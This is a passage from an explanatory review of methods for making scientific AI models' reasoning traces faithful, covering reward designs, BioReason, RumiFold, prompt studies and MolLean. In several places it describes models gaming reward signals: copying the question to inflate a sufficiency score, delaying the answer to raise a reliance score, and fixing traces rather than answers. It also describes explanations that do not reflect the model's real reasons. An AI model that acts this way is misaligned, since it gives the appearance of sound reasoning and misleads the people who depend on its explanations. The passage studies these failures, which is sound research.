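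A similar reward can work in any field where software can check individual claims. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) gives the general form:

reasoning reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

Each r is a score from 0 to 1 for one kind of claim, and the weights w add up to 1. A program extracts the claims from a structured trace and checks them against rules or a solver's output, so no language model has to judge them. But a trace could still get the maximum score for true claims that had no effect on the answer.

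### Rewarding use of the trace

Yu and colleagues instead rewarded their model for depending on its trace. In some training runs, they added the reliance score to the reward for a correct answer. In others, they added a sufficiency score, which was 1 if a second model gave the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together. They deleted every occurrence of the answer from the trace before giving it to the second model.

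Training on either score generally improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with answer-only rewards. The model could have raised its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also removed paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained.

Giving the model good examples before reinforcement learning also helped. On eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero, the researchers first had the model imitate 64 traces from a stronger model. Its final reliance score was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples, and its accuracy was also higher.

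If both scores are high, the model depends on its trace, and a reader can work out the answer from it. This is closer to faithfulness than true claims alone. But the trace could still omit a hint that decided which argument the model made. The reliance score would also rise if the model learned to put off settling on an answer until the end of the trace, whatever the text said. These were small general models solving puzzles, so the methods still need testing on scientific models.

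### Teaching BioReason to name a mutation

BioReason's explanations usually began with the wrong DNA change, so Fang and colleagues tried training it to name the right one. In the training examples, they replaced the long reasoning trace with a single line that gave the position of the change, the original base and the new base. They put the disease after this line and gave both extra weight in training.

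They then tested the model on 145 questions with real and shuffled DNA. The figures below are averages over three training runs with DNA sequences 257 bases long.

| DNA given to the model | Named the change correctly | Named the disease correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 67.1% | 97.0% |
| Shuffled | 12.2% | 94.9% |

Shuffling the DNA reduced the model's accuracy by 54.9 points on the mutation but only 2.1 points on the disease. Its statement about the mutation now depended on the DNA, but its disease prediction hardly depended on the DNA or the stated mutation. With shuffled DNA, it usually stated the wrong mutation and then named the right disease. It could usually predict the disease without the mutation because the gene's name alone was enough to answer 91.7% of these questions.

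The model had not learned a general way to find mutations, either. For 135 of the 145 questions, the same pair of normal and mutated sequences had appeared in training with different text. When Fang and colleagues tested it on 72 questions with new sequences, including some from another test set, its accuracy at naming the change fell to 14.8%. Always guessing the most common change would have scored 11.1%. The model had probably memorised which change went with which sequence.

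Training that makes models more accurate doesn't necessarily make their explanations more faithful. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 biological models for *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*. The models that best balanced performance on familiar and unfamiliar problems were trained briefly to imitate examples, then for longer with reinforcement learning. But the more accurate versions of BioReason from this work did not consistently use the DNA more.

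Fang and colleagues suggest rewarding models for responding correctly when their biological input changes. For example, a model could receive the same text twice, each time with a mutation that causes a different disease. It would have to use the DNA to earn the full reward, but it might still explain its answer badly.

### Training RumiFold on its own folds

RumiFold's training came closest to rewarding a model for accurately reporting something it had computed. Once the model could predict protein structures, Lu and colleagues asked it questions about them in words, such as how far apart two residues were or which residues were in contact. They marked its answers against its own predicted structure and not the real one. If the model placed two residues 12 ångströms apart when the true distance was 8, the correct answer was 12. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

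RumiFold's folds are often close to the real ones, so it could still learn to answer from the encoded sequence without using its fold. An earlier analysis found that some answers came straight from the encoding. The researchers therefore added noise to the encoding for a quarter of the questions in later training. This produced a worse fold, and they marked the answers against that fold.

The trained model reported distances in its own protein folds with an average error of 2.6 ångströms. Lu and colleagues then disabled seven attention heads, components that move information between positions, while the model read the question. These heads also help it fold proteins. The error rose to 6.6 ångströms, but disabling seven random heads from the same layers did not change it. The model's answers therefore seem to depend on some of the components it uses for folding.

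This is good evidence that a model can learn to report on its own predictions. But the reports describe the structure RumiFold predicted, not why it predicted it. The ability also doesn't seem to extend to its explanations of function, since it usually kept citing a residue after the researchers had erased its record of that residue. RumiFold's training as a whole also lowered its scores on four general tests by 14 to 21 points.

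### Prompts, examples and instruction tuning

Most users of commercial models can't retrain them, but they can change the prompt. In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested several prompts on questions from medical licensing exams. They used the method of Matton and colleagues, which scores an explanation from −1 to 1 by how closely the reasons it cites match the concepts that influenced the answer.

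| Prompt | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, then answer | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| The same, after ten worked examples | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Answer, then explain | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Choose which hidden details to see, then answer | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

No prompt was best for all three models. These results are too uncertain to support McMillan and colleagues' conclusion that prompts and examples strongly affect faithfulness. The scores come from only 20 questions, and the 90% confidence interval for the first score in the table runs from −0.11 to 0.47.

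The same problem affects their finding on instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The two tuned Llama models scored 0.22 and 0.29, compared with 0.08 and 0.02 for the untuned versions, but the intervals overlap widely. The researchers also warn that tuned models may score better because they follow instructions more consistently, not because their explanations match their reasons more closely.

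Changing the prompt also did little to improve Cell2Sentence-Scale's lists of genes. With the original prompt, 11.2% of the cited genes were characteristic of the cell's true type. With the seven alternative prompts that Fang and colleagues tried, the figure ranged from 10.4% to 13.3%. It was lowest for the prompt with a worked example, which also reduced the model's accuracy from 40% to 18%.

The prompt with hidden details replaced key details of the question with placeholders, and the model chose which ones to reveal before answering. This didn't clearly improve the scores, and GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. But it guaranteed that any detail left hidden could not influence the final answer, which ordinary prompting cannot do.

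### Making the explanation part of the computation

Some systems make the explanation a necessary step on the way to the answer, as DENDRAL did with its rules. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network of this kind. It first scores a set of named concepts and then calculates its answer from those scores alone. An invented model of solubility might use the formula

log solubility = 1 + 0.5 × hydroxyl groups − 0.01 × molecular weight

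For ethanol, which has one hydroxyl group and a molecular weight of about 46, the result is 1.04. The formula gives the exact contribution of each concept. If the network miscounts the hydroxyl groups, the explanation is wrong about the molecule but still faithful to the calculation. The scores are the weak point because one labelled "hydroxyl groups" might also contain information about other features that helped the network predict solubility, which would make the label misleading.

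*MolLean* does something similar with a language model, without retraining it. The model writes a list of operations, a program carries them out, and the resulting molecule is the answer. If the model starts with ethanol and attaches a methyl group to the end of its carbon chain, the answer is 1-propanol. The model therefore can't describe one set of changes and then return an unrelated molecule, as Magistral Small did when asked for a more soluble compound.

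The list explains less when its steps are larger. MolLean also lets the model propose a complete molecule in a single step, and the prompt for one task recommends this as the fastest route. The list then accurately records how the program built the answer, but not how the model found it. The claims that the program checks may also be true without being the reason the model proposed that molecule.

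With this format and the chance to revise rejected traces, Qwen3.6-27B was more accurate on all 12 tasks than with ordinary written reasoning. Its accuracy at predicting reaction products rose from 35.0% to 62.8%, though it had no such feedback when using ordinary reasoning. On caption-to-molecule questions, the later revisions mostly repaired the trace rather than the answer. After the second revision, the share of traces that passed rose by another 11.7 percentage points, but the share of correct answers rose by only 2 points.

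Training changes how often explanations have a desirable property, but it can't guarantee that any particular explanation has it. A system's design can guarantee this, within limits.

| Approach | What it provides | Guaranteed for every answer? | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | More correct answers | No | Whether the reasoning is true or used |
| Reward for true claims, as in Chem-R-Faithful | Fewer detectable false claims | No | Whether the claims influenced the answer |
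| Reward for using the trace | Answers that depend more on the text | No | Which reasons mattered and what the text omits |
| Training on the model's own folds, as in RumiFold | Better reports of the predicted structure | No | Why the model predicted that structure |
| Hiding details until the model asks for them | No influence from details that stay hidden | Yes | How the model used the visible details |
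| Concept bottleneck | An answer calculated only from the concept scores | Yes | Whether each score means what its label says |
| MolLean | An answer built by the listed operations | Yes | Why the model chose those operations |

If a MolLean trace removes a chlorine atom, for instance, a chemist can be sure that this step helped produce the final molecule. The model might have removed the chlorine to make the compound less toxic, or because it had often seen the resulting molecule in training. Finding out why would require an experiment on the model.
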